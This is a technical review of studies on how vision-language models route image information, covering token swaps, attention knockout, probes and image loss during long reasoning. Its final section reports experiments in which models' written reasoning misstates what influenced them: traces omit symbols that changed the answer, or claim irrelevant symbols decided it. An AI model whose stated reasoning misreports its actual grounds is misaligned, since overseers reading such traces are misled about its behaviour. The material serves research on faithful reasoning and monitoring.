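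The main model was Qwen3-VL-4B. It answered correctly on all the drawings. On the photographs, it was correct 98% of the time for recognition, 85% for relations and 56% for localization. The swaps used only pairs in which it answered correctly for both pictures. The table shows the results of swapping the text tokens in every layer.

| Task | Pictures | Pairs | Answer follows the visual tokens (%) | Answer follows the text tokens (%) |
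|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Drawings | 200 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition | Photographs | 61 | 96.7 | 3.3 |
| Relations | Drawings | 200 | 2.0 | 98.0 |
| Relations | Photographs | 959 | 8.6 | 91.4 |
| Localization | Drawings | 200 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Localization | Photographs | 1,770 | 10.1 | 89.9 |

The model used the direct pathway for recognition and the text-mediated pathway for relations. Swaps in single layers gave the same result. For recognition, swapping the visual tokens had a large effect throughout the network, while swapping the text tokens had no effect at any layer. For relations, the swaps that had an effect were of the visual tokens in the early layers, the text tokens in the middle layers and the final token in the later layers, so the information passed through the text before reaching the answer.

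In the localization task, the route depended on whether the pictures were photographs or drawings. Salazar and colleagues suggest that photographs contain other objects, so the model may first have to find the one the question names. Each drawing for this task shows a single shape on a white background, so the model doesn't have to search for it.

These results come from prompts that asked for a single word without listing any options. When the prompt listed the possible answers, swapping the text tokens in the middle layers substantially affected recognition too. This agrees with Testa and colleagues' finding that models connect a video to the text mainly at the answer options. Rewording the questions without adding options didn't change the main pathway in any task.

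The pattern also held in two larger Qwen3-VL models and in InternVL3.5-4B. It was weakest in Qwen3-VL-8B, which followed the text tokens on 79.5% of the relation drawings. LLaVA-1.5-7B differed in that it used the text-mediated pathway for localization even in drawings.

### Text tokens as a fallback

The results for recognition could mean that the text tokens contain no information about the object, or that they do but the model relies on the visual tokens anyway. To find out which, Salazar and colleagues gave the text tokens the states they had with the real picture, but replaced the picture itself with random noise so that the visual tokens contained no conflicting information about the object.

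On the drawings, the model always chose the right answer from the possible answers. On photographs it had previously answered correctly, it was right 82% of the time for recognition, 95% for relations and 96% for localization. With a black or white picture instead of noise, recognition accuracy rose to 92%. The text tokens therefore contain the object's identity, but the model hardly uses it when the visual tokens are intact.

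The restoration score can mislead. For localization in drawings, it was only 0.08, although accuracy was 100%. The model's most probable word was "center" in 399 of 400 cases, which left little probability for the correct answer. But the correct answer always ranked highest among the four positions that counted as answers.

Kaduri and colleagues found that the tokens of "describe the image" contained nothing useful about color or number. When Salazar and colleagues asked about a particular property, the question's tokens contained information about it. They didn't ask about numbers, so it remains open whether the tokens of "How many legs does this animal have?" hold a count.

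Salazar and colleagues then blocked attention in all layers of Qwen3-VL-4B. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Task | Pictures | Final token can't read the image | Question can't read the image | Final token can't read the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Drawings | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition | Photographs | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Relations | Drawings | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
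| Relations | Photographs | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Localization | Drawings | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localization | Photographs | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

For recognition, the swaps showed that the model relies almost entirely on the direct pathway, yet blocking that pathway did not hurt its performance. With the knockout result alone, an experimenter might have concluded that the final token never receives information directly from the image. The noise test explains the knockout result, since it showed that the text tokens contain enough information for the model to do the task without the direct pathway.

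Even in relations, where nearly all answers followed the text tokens, stopping the final token from reading the question had almost no effect. The information may have gone through special tokens that the experiment didn't block, such as those that mark the end of the user's turn. The direct pathway may also have taken over. Salazar and colleagues leave the explanation open.

Knockout can also exaggerate how much information a path carries. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, stopping the question's tokens from reading the image lowered accuracy on shape recognition from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no image. Yet the shape may not reach the answer through those tokens, since Salazar and colleagues report that swapping states in LLaVA gave the same overall pattern as in Qwen, apart from localization. The question's tokens may instead have to read something from the image before the final token can look up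 the shape. This would resemble what happened when Kaduri and colleagues cut the same link and InternVL2 responded that it couldn't see images.

### Why the knockout studies disagreed

These results support the explanation that Neo and colleagues disagreed with Zhang and colleagues because the two groups worded their questions differently. When Salazar and colleagues used Neo and colleagues' questions, they found the direct pathway in 97% of cases. Listing the possible answers in the question, as many of Zhang and colleagues' questions do, made the text tokens matter more.

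The sizes of the effects still don't match. In LLaVA-1.5, blocking the final token from attending to an object's visual tokens reduced performance on Neo and colleagues' questions by a third. In Qwen3-VL-4B, blocking it from attending to the whole image did not reduce performance on questions of this kind. The newer model may be better at using other routes when the direct one is blocked. LLaVA lost only half a point in Salazar and colleagues' test of the direct link, but that test used simple shapes, which the question's tokens may retain more easily than a toothbrush in someone's hand.

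### A text-mediated answer can still come from the image

An answer that follows the text tokens doesn't have to come from the language prior, because those tokens already contained information from the image. The questions in each pair were identical, so any effect of the swap must come from the other image.

A photograph and its mirror image show the same objects in the same surroundings, so a language prior would favor the same answer for both. The test included only pairs for which the model answered "left" for one image and "right" for the other. After the swap, 91% of the answers followed the text states, which is especially clear evidence that visual detail had reached the text.

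The direct pathway can deliver a cue. A cue requires only an object's identity, which the final token gets from the visual tokens during recognition.

### How models represent positions

Two other studies examined what the states contain when a model answers questions about positions. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also used photographs and their mirror images, and swapped either all the visual tokens, all the text tokens or only the words that name the objects. Swapping the visual tokens had a strong effect in the early layers, and swapping the text tokens had more effect in later ones. Swapping the object words mattered only in a narrow band of middle layers. Kang and colleagues conclude that the model attaches each object's location to the word that names the object, then works out the relation between the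 objects from those words.

As a control, they recolored the picture instead of mirroring it. Their measure was the share of the change between the two pictures' answers that the swap reproduced:

belief shift = (p₁ − pₛ) / (p₁ − p₂)

Here every p is the probability of the correct answer for the first picture. With recolored pictures, the values varied erratically between about −20 and 20, which Kang and colleagues interpret as noise. But recoloring a dog hardly affects whether it is to the left of a cat, so p₁ − p₂ is close to zero, and dividing by it would give erratic values whatever effect the swap had. The control therefore provides little evidence, though the results with mirrored pictures don't depend on it.

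They also tried to isolate the location. They placed objects in each cell of a four-by-four grid, took the state of the object's word and subtracted its average over all the cells:

location vector = state with the object in this cell − average state over all cells

Averaging over many objects gave one vector per cell. The researchers then used these vectors to shift the internal states of object words toward the opposite location in new photographs. This reversed the model's preference between the correct answer and its opposite in a median of about 64% of cases across 11 models. Random vectors of the same length reversed it in 29.5% of cases.

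Location vectors affect the answer, but the result for random vectors shows that the adjustment was strong enough to disrupt the models by itself. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) warns that probes and this kind of steering can overstate how much a model relies on an image unless the experimenter also removes the image. The mirror swaps are better evidence because they insert states that the model produced from a picture.

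Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, asked a question with two parts. Each picture showed three colored squares in a row, and the model had to give the color of a square next to a reference square. Suppose the first picture has a red square on the left and a blue one on the right, and the question asks about the left one. In the second picture, the question asks about the right one, which is black. The researchers moved only the final token's state from the second run to the first, one layer at a time. In Qwen2-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, the answer changed as follows:

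| Layer of the swap | Answer | What the final token had received from the second run |
|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | Red | Nothing that affects the answer |
| 20–22 | Blue | The position "right", but no color |
| 23–27 | Black | The color |

The middle row is the most informative because it shows that the final token retrieves information from the image late in the network. The swapped state directed the model to the right side, and the model then read the color there from the first picture's visual tokens, which the swap had not changed.

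Cui and colleagues also investigated where the model gets the squares' positions. A linear probe could read the positions from the visual tokens before the language model had processed those tokens. The probe was almost perfect at the squares, and it also found positions in background strips lined up with the nearest square. Swapping only the visual tokens of the left and right squares didn't reliably change the answer, but swapping the strips as well did, in layers up to about 24. The image encoder had evidently spread each position over a large part of the picture.

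This complicates tests that hide or replace an object's region, because the background can still show where the object was even if the test removes information about what it was.

The language model can also compute positions itself. Cui and colleagues took each square's visual tokens from an image showing that square alone in the center, and the background tokens from an empty image. This removed the order of the squares but kept their colors. Accuracy fell substantially but stayed above the 33% expected from guessing. Swapping only the squares' tokens in layers 11–20 now changed the answer, so the language model had reconstructed the order there. Takishita and colleagues found a similar ability to compensate when they weakened the encoder's representations of body parts.

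Strengthening the encoder's signal improved answers about ordinary photographs. Cui and colleagues added the probes' directions to all the visual tokens, without telling the model where any object was. Accuracy rose from 60% to 82% for Qwen2-VL-2B and from 53% to 72% for Gemma-3-4B. This corrected 54% and 40% of the models' mistakes, while adding random directions corrected only 13% and 10%. The researchers chose the strength separately for each photograph, which probably inflates these numbers, but the gains persisted when they chose it using other photographs. The visual tokens therefore already contained usable positions in many of the cases the models got wrong.

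The results of Kang and colleagues, who emphasize words, are compatible with those of Cui and colleagues, who emphasize visual tokens. Salazar and colleagues point out that a left-right question compares two positions, while Cui and colleagues' question about squares ends with recognizing a color. The two studies also explain different things. Positions can originate in the image encoder and still reach the answer through the words.

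### Counts that a model represents but doesn't report

All these swaps began with questions the model could answer. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) examines the internal states of models that fail on edited pictures. It uses 197 pairs of pictures from VLMBias, each an ordinary picture and an edited version with a different correct number. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of the 138 pictures it first got right, it gave the same answer after the edit.

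Zhou and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to predict a number from one to nine using the final token's state. The training images were ordinary photographs of countable objects, so the probes couldn't have learned each animal's usual number of legs from the edited pictures. When the model gave the usual number for an edited picture, a reliable probe at some intermediate layer gave the true number a probability above 50% in 49.8% of cases for the three-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the seven-billion-parameter one. In later layers, the probes favored the usual number.

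This is more specific than finding the extra leg in the image encoder, because the number had already reached the token that produces the answer. But there were many layers to probe, and a probe whose output fluctuates from layer to layer will sometimes favor the correct number by chance. It would be useful to compare this result with how often the same probes gave more than 50% to a number that was neither usual nor correct, such as one leg for a three-legged bird.

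The researchers next asked whether a larger change inside the model goes with a larger change in its output. For each pair, they calculated

internal change = probe margin for the edited picture − probe margin for the ordinary picture

output change = output margin for the edited picture − output margin for the ordinary picture

A margin is the score for the edited number minus the score for the usual number. In layers 12–23 of the smaller model, an increase of one standard deviation in the internal change was associated with an increase of only 0.12 in the output change. In layers 24–35, the increase was 0.88. In LLaVA-1.6 and the larger Qwen model, the relationship was also strong only in the later layers.

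The strong relationship near the last layer is expected, since the model computes its output from that layer's state. The weak relationship in the middle layers could mean that the model doesn't use the number there, or that probes trained on ordinary photographs give very noisy readings on edited pictures.

To test for a causal effect, Zhou and colleagues ran the smaller model on the ordinary picture and replaced the final token's state with the one from the edited picture. Swaps in the early and middle layers had little effect on the output margin. The average effect was 0.067 just before layer 27, 0.223 just after it, and 0.301 at the last layer. Almost all of the jump at layer 27 came from attention, which added 0.160, while the feed-forward network added nothing.

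The last of these numbers says the most about evidence and cues. A swap at the last layer simply reproduces the output for the edited picture, so 0.301 is the average effect of the edit itself. Since the margin is a difference between log-probabilities, the odds of the edited number against the usual one rose by a factor of

e^0.301 ≈ 1.35

In the three-legged ostrich example, each picture favors its own number by a factor of 5, so even the model with poor perception would change its odds by a factor of 25 between the two pictures. An average factor of 1.35 is close to what the cue hypothesis predicts. Since the factor is above 1, the edit does move the answer in the right direction, but for most pictures the change is much too small.

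### Whether an early swap can show that information is unused

Zhou and colleagues interpret the small effects before layer 27 as evidence that the model represents the visual detail long before it uses it. The swaps can't establish this because, as the researchers note when describing the method, the final token can still attend to all the earlier tokens after the swap, which still come from the ordinary picture.

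Suppose a model relies entirely on the image, and its final token looks up the number of legs at layer 27. An experimenter replaces that token's state at layer 15 with its state for the three-legged bird. At layer 27, the token still reads two legs from the unchanged visual tokens, or from question tokens that had read them. The answer doesn't change, even though the model used the image.

Cui and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2-VL-7B, which answered nearly every question about the colored squares correctly. Swapping the internal state of its final token had no effect until layer 20 of 28, about the same relative depth as the jump in Zhou and colleagues' model. A late effect therefore seems to be normal in these models rather than a sign that they ignore the image. It also makes sense that the jump came from attention, which is how the final token gets information from other tokens.

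The swaps show that the number a probe finds at the final token in the middle layers isn't enough to determine the answer when later layers can use other information. Two further experiments would narrow down the explanation. The first would make the same swap and then block the final token's attention to the image and the question, so that nothing could replace the inserted number. The second would repeat the swaps with ordinary photographs of, say, two and three cups, which the model can count. If swapping in the middle layers had no effect there either, the language prior would not explain why it has no effect on edited pictures.

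### Answers that survive blurring

Zhou and colleagues also tested behavior on twelve benchmarks by blurring the whole image in seven steps and comparing the models' answers. Zhang's sensitivity index instead compares probabilities after one region is blurred. Zhou and colleagues counted an answer as unchanged only if it stayed the same at every step, including the last, where even the outlines of objects were indistinguishable. On average, 32% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers never changed, compared with 29% for the 7B version and 48% for LLaVA-1.6.

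The unchanged answers were about as accurate as the models' answers to the original pictures. This was clearest on RePOPE, a corrected version of the POPE questions about whether an object is present. Overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% under the strongest blur, but about half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were correct.

A model that uses the image for every question could produce similar numbers. Suppose half of the questions are about absent objects, and the model answers "no" whenever it can't make out the object. With the original pictures, it is right 93% of the time. Under heavy blur, it answers "no" to everything, so its accuracy falls to 50%. The answers that don't change are its original "no" answers, which are about half of the total and about 93% correct.

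Other unchanged answers do look like recall. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was asked what some cows were eating in a picture shown at different levels of blur. It answered "hay" every time, although the correct answer was grains. When the picture was sharper, the model justified this answer by describing what the picture supposedly showed. As the blur increased, its explanation shifted to the general knowledge that cows eat hay. The visual claims therefore apparently did not determine the answer, even when the picture was clear.

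Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged answer can be justified when enough evidence remains. Their test is better suited to judging benchmarks than models, because it shows which questions a model can get right without fine detail.

### Visual information that the language model fails to use

The case that VLMs leave visual information unused is stronger when the image encoder can solve a task that the VLM can't. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared open VLMs with a direct readout of their own image encoders on six visual tasks, including depth estimation and finding the same point in two pictures. The VLMs did much worse than their encoders, often close to chance. In one example, where the task is to choose which of four labelled points corresponds to a reference point, the encoder readout chooses correctly and the VLM doesn't.

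Fu and colleagues tested three explanations. The first was that visual information degrades as it passes through the language model. Probes at every layer were about as accurate as the encoder, which is evidence against this. The second was that the models misunderstand the prompt. Adding learned vectors before the prompt helped a little, but the benefit leveled off after one to five vectors. The third was that the language model doesn't use the visual information. When the researchers trained the encoder, the connecting network and the language model separately, training the language model helped most. It also produced the largest reduction in the models' tendency to favor particular answer options, which was present even without an image.

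Better results after training don't fully identify what was wrong before. A direct readout doesn't require understanding a question or matching a point to the letter "C", and training may have taught the language model these parts of the task. Language models also usually have far more weights than the other two components, so training them can change more. In Zhou and colleagues' work with edited pictures, training the language model in Qwen2.5-VL-3B on VLMBias pairs raised accuracy from 11.6% to 65.2%. The visual tokens may therefore have already contained the right numbers, but the model may also have memorized some answers, since the training pictures were altered versions of pictures from the same dataset.

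Other studies locate the problem after the encoder. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) tested how well models judge the slant of a surface from its texture. Probes in four VLMs suggested that the information was available in the encoder but lost at the transition to language. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) improved the accuracy of several model families without training, by using attention in the deep layers to find the relevant part of the image and masking the rest.

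The visual tokens may still lose some detail inside the language model. According to *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025), information about object outlines builds up over the first two-thirds of the layers and then drops steeply. A text token that attends to the visual tokens in the last third may therefore get less information from them, at least for tasks that depend on object outlines.

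Names may explain part of the gap between encoders and VLMs. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) found that models match things across pictures much better when those things have names, even though probes find enough visual information either way. Teaching a model made-up names for unfamiliar shapes closed much of the gap, because the model could then turn each shape into a word and compare the words. Training it directly on the matching task worked better still, and the resulting model depended less on names. Matching by name uses the picture as a cue, because the comparison leaves out any detail that the name doesn't cover, such as a third leg on an ostrich.

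## How long the image keeps its influence as an answer is written

A model that has turned a shape into a word can go on working with the word alone. The same thing can happen during a long written answer. Each word the model generates joins the text tokens, and the model can attend to it when generating all later words. Once the model has described part of a picture, it can take that information from its description instead of from the visual tokens.

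Suppose the three-legged ostrich needs a $40 shoe for each foot, and we ask a model for the total cost. The model might first write "The ostrich has two legs" and then multiply 2 by 40. The multiplication doesn't require the image, so the mistake carries through to the answer of $80. If the model had written "three legs", the same multiplication would have given the correct answer, $120.

This differs from the text-mediated pathway within a prompt, because the information has to pass through a word the model generated. The model might have given "two" a probability of 0.55 and "three" 0.45, but the written word "two" doesn't show how close the two probabilities were.

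### Removing the image partway through

*Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how long a model needs its image. The test used QVQ-72B-Preview, an early reasoning model, which writes a long trace of intermediate steps before it answers. The questions were mostly math problems with pictures, from the MathVista benchmark. The researchers first excluded the 30.9% of questions that the model could answer from the text alone.

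For the rest, they let the model write its reasoning and divided it into eight equal parts. They kept the first few parts, removed the image and the internal states computed from it, and had the model continue from the text. Removing the image halfway through lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, from 43.1% to 40.9%. Removing it early lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

Sun and colleagues call this visual forgetting and conclude that the model relies too much on its own text in the later stages. But a model that has already written down the relevant facts no longer needs the image, and their filter supports this explanation. The model couldn't answer these questions from their text alone, yet with half of its own reasoning added, it did almost as well as with the image, so that half must have contained information from the image. It may even have contained the answer, since a model can reach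 its conclusion early and use the rest of its reasoning to check it.

Their remedy, take-along visual conditioning, shows the model a compressed version of the image again partway through its answer, with a prompt such as "Let me see the image again". The models scored 3.4 points above the previous best average on five mathematical benchmarks. However, the researchers also trained them on reasoning traces from QVQ, so this gain doesn't isolate the effect of showing the image again.

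In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test. They showed three existing reasoning models the image again at four points in the trace, without retraining them. Average accuracy rose by about 1.5 points, so showing the image again did supply something the models had missed, but not very often.

Tian and colleagues also stopped the reasoning at intermediate points and asked for an immediate answer. On two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual detail, accuracy rose with more reasoning, then fell by over two points from its peak. GPT-5 classified 55% of one model's wrong answers as perception errors and 33% as logic errors. In about a third of the perception errors, the model had given the correct answer at an earlier stopping point. This fraction overstates how often later reasoning caused the error, because every additional stopping point gives the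 model another chance to guess correctly.

### Facts the text states and facts it leaves out

If written facts can replace the image, a model that loses access to the image should lose only the facts it didn't write down. In *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction across the turns of a conversation. They selected two facts from each of 80 images and gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B an earlier answer that stated only one of them. Then they blocked access to the image and measured how strongly the model preferred the correct answer about each fact over a wrong one.

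Blocking the image lowered this preference by 1.78 on a logarithmic scale, so the questions required vision. Stating a fact in the earlier answer raised the preference by 3.87 when the image was no longer available. It also made the image less useful for answering the later question in 79 of the 80 cases. When the earlier answer left a fact out, the model's states contained no reliable trace of it that could help the model answer. The same difference between stated and unstated facts appeared when Qwen wrote the descriptions itself, and in a second model, Idefics3.

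The alternative reading therefore holds only for facts the model has already written down. If a model has written "an ostrich on dry grass", it no longer needs the image to identify the species, but it still needs the image to count the legs. A reasoning trace may be more complete than an answer in a conversation, because the model already has the question when it writes the trace. Chen and colleagues didn't test this within a single trace.

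### Attention from one word to the next

Much of the argument for visual forgetting rests on attention. In QVQ, the image's share of attention fell as the trace got longer, and after about 20% of the trace the image was barely visible in the attention maps. *Persistent Visual Memory* (2026) reports that the share falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of tokens written. This follows from the way attention divides a fixed total:

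image share = Zᵥ / (Zᵥ + Zₜ)

The image's share of attention is Zᵥ / (Zᵥ + Zₜ), where Zᵥ is the sum of the exponentiated attention scores of the visual tokens and Zₜ is the same sum for the text. If the visual tokens' scores stay the same, this share falls as the answer gets longer, because each new word adds to Zₜ while the number of visual tokens is fixed. For example, if Zᵥ is 1,000, the prompt adds 1,000 to Zₜ and each new word adds 1, the image's share is 50% at the start, 25% after 2,000 words and 10% after 8,000.

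A low share of attention also doesn't mean that later answers won't depend on the image. Chen and colleagues compared regions of the image and found a slightly negative correlation (−0.10) between the attention a region received during the first question and how much later answers depended on that region.

*Remember-R1* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that attention to the image declined less in correct responses than in incorrect ones. Sustained attention may help the model answer correctly, but the difference could also arise because hard questions lead to both more mistakes and longer traces, which dilute attention.

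Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, tracked attention to the image through short answers and found that it doesn't just decline. They gave four models a picture of a fruit and an unrelated math puzzle, and asked them to name the fruit and then solve the puzzle, using a fixed sentence for each. For every word of the answer, the researchers measured attention to the image, the puzzle, the instruction and the words already written, then subtracted each source's average.

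Attention to the image peaked when the models wrote the name of the fruit, and attention to the puzzle peaked when they wrote the number. Reversing the order of the tasks reversed the order of the peaks. Between the two tasks, the models attended to the instruction again. Attention to their own earlier words rose throughout. When a model answered two questions about a chart, its attention to the chart rose for each answer.

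Blocking access to the image confirmed that these peaks matter. Without blocking, LLaVA-OneVision-7B named the fruit correctly 64.9% of the time. Accuracy rose slightly, to 70.9%, when Gupta and colleagues blocked the image only while the model wrote "The fruit in the image is". When they blocked it at the name itself, accuracy fell to 15.0%, and the model often answered "banana" or "apple", as we'd expect from a language prior. The same block reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 65.3% to 28.5%, often because the model answered that there was no fruit.

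An image can therefore determine an answer through a single word, so averaging its influence over the whole response would make it look unimportant. More attention to the image can also make answers less accurate. In a task where models had to report what a picture and its conflicting caption each showed, increasing attention to the right source at the right word raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy from 21.3% to 49.8%, while increasing attention to the image throughout lowered it to 8.6%. These answers were at most 128 tokens long, so the results may not apply to reasoning traces of several thousand tokens.

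### Comparing next words with and without the image

Another method measures the image's effect on the model's output directly. The experimenter takes a finished text and runs the model on it twice, once with the original image and once with an altered or missing one. At each step t, this gives two distributions over the next word:

pₜ = P(next word | original image, question, text so far)

qₜ = P(next word | altered image, question, same text so far)

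One way to compare them is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the Kullback-Leibler divergences from their midpoint m:

difference at step t = ½ KL(pₜ ‖ m) + ½ KL(qₜ ‖ m), where m = (pₜ + qₜ) / 2

The result is zero if the image makes no difference to the next word.

Visual contrastive decoding, which Leng and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the same comparison to choose words, and Favero and colleagues developed a related method. In its basic form, the model's score for each word becomes

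adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with original image − α × score with distorted image

where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose "two" scores 2.4 with either image, while "three" scores 2.0 with the original and 0.5 with the distorted one. The model would normally write "two". With α = 1, "two" keeps its 2.4 and "three" gets 4.0 − 0.5 = 3.5, so the model writes "three". The correction favors words that the image supports over words that the language prior would suggest anyway.

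If the difference between pₜ and qₜ shrinks over a reasoning trace, the pixels have less direct effect on the next word, given the text already written. But later words may still depend on the image, because both runs contain the same text, which the model wrote with the original image. If that text includes "The ostrich has three legs", both runs will complete "3 × 40 =" with "120". The difference at that step is zero, even though the answer came from the image. It would also be zero if the model had written "two legs" from its language prior. To measure the image's total influence, the experimenter has to let the model write the whole answer again with the altered image, so that the description can change too.

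Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, looked at the final answer instead of every word. They took multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered incorrectly and kept between 0% and 100% of its reasoning. At each point, they measured how much the original image favored an option compared with a blank, a blurred and an unrelated image:

visual lift = P(option | original image) − average P(option | replacement image)

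Before any reasoning, the correct option scored slightly higher than the wrong one (0.285 against 0.268). After a quarter of the reasoning, the wrong option was ahead, and it stayed ahead. Yet the visual lift of the correct option rose from 0.036 at the start to 0.074 at the end, while that of the wrong option fell from 0.026 to 0.015. In these cases, the image's influence grew, but the text outweighed it.

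The researchers then left the reasoning unchanged and shifted some attention from the text to relevant image patches while the model wrote its final answer. This corrected 7–18% of wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, and made 1–3% of correct answers wrong. Across six models and five benchmarks, accuracy rose by 2.6 points on average. The models could therefore still use some visual evidence at this stage, although most wrong answers stayed wrong.

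### Models that claim to look again

Reasoning models often write sentences such as "Wait, let me check the figure again". If such a check worked, it could catch a misread detail before the error spread. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these checks work by swapping the image when a model writes such a sentence.

The researchers used problems from MathVista and three other benchmarks to build 800 pairs of similar images for which the same question has different correct answers. After a model had reasoned about the first image, they added a sentence announcing another look at the image, swapped in the second image and let the model continue. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about the second image for some of the 15 models. "Thinking" versions are trained in long reasoning, while "Instruct" versions are the ordinary ones.

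| Model | Version | Second image from the start | Second image after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Instruct | 79.6 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Thinking | 84.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Instruct | 81.1 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Thinking | 88.8 | 34.1 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B | Instruct | 63.3 | 29.0 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B | Thinking | 79.9 | 19.6 |

Accuracy fell steadily as Shi and colleagues kept more of the old reasoning. The added sentence doesn't explain the failure, because results were similar or worse when they swapped the image at points where a model had written, unprompted, that it would check.

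A check that misses a swapped image will probably also miss a misread one, because in both cases the text conflicts with the picture. Failures on swapped images are therefore probably relevant to normal use, even though images don't change there and relying on earlier text could seem reasonable.

The models could still use the new image. When the user asked for the check in a new message, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking's accuracy recovered from 34.1% to 85.4%, so the length of the earlier text can't be the whole problem. Attention to the image rose about twice as much after the user's request as after the model's own announcement. Doubling the attention weights on the image also raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%, almost halfway back to its normal 76.0%. This is better evidence that attention affects the answers than a falling attention share is, because the researchers changed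 the attention directly.

Tian and colleagues got a better result by inserting phrases such as "I need to see the image" into the reasoning. Attention to the image rose sharply, and accuracy declined less. This is compatible with Shi and colleagues' finding, because announcing a check of the image also raised attention to it somewhat in their experiment. A modest increase may help when the text is mostly right but not be enough to override a whole reasoning trace about a different image.

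### Images that affect answers without being mentioned

A written trace can also be wrong about what the image contributed. It can leave out an influence the image did have, or describe things the image doesn't show. In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a model given a blank gray picture wrote that a cave entrance was below some trees.

In *A Heart Means Recursion*, Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied such hidden influences by adding simple colored symbols to a programming task. The program could use either a loop or recursion, in which a function calls itself. Without an image, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 never chose recursion in 20 attempts. With a red heart and an instruction to look at the image, both chose recursion every time. Random noise and ordinary photographs had no such effect on these two models.

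Gemini 3.1 Pro chose recursion 40% of the time without an image. When a symbol changed this rate by at least ten percentage points, 71.5% of the model's reasoning traces described the symbol as irrelevant. This figure probably overstates how often the traces were wrong. If each rate is based on 20 attempts, as the study's description of its method suggests, about half of the symbols with no effect would still appear to change the rate by that much through chance. For those symbols, that description would be correct.

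The evidence from GPT-5.4 is clearer. When the researchers added a symbol without telling the model to look at it, some symbols raised its use of recursion from zero to 50%, but it never mentioned the image in its traces. But when they told it to look, it claimed in 74.7% of its traces for symbols that had no effect that the symbol had determined its choice.

The image's influence doesn't seem to depend on the model putting the symbol into words. Captions such as "an image of a pink heart" had little effect when they replaced the images, and most symbols that worked as images didn't work as text. An image can therefore affect the answer in ways that don't appear in the written reasoning, so a trace that never mentions the image doesn't show that the model ignored it.
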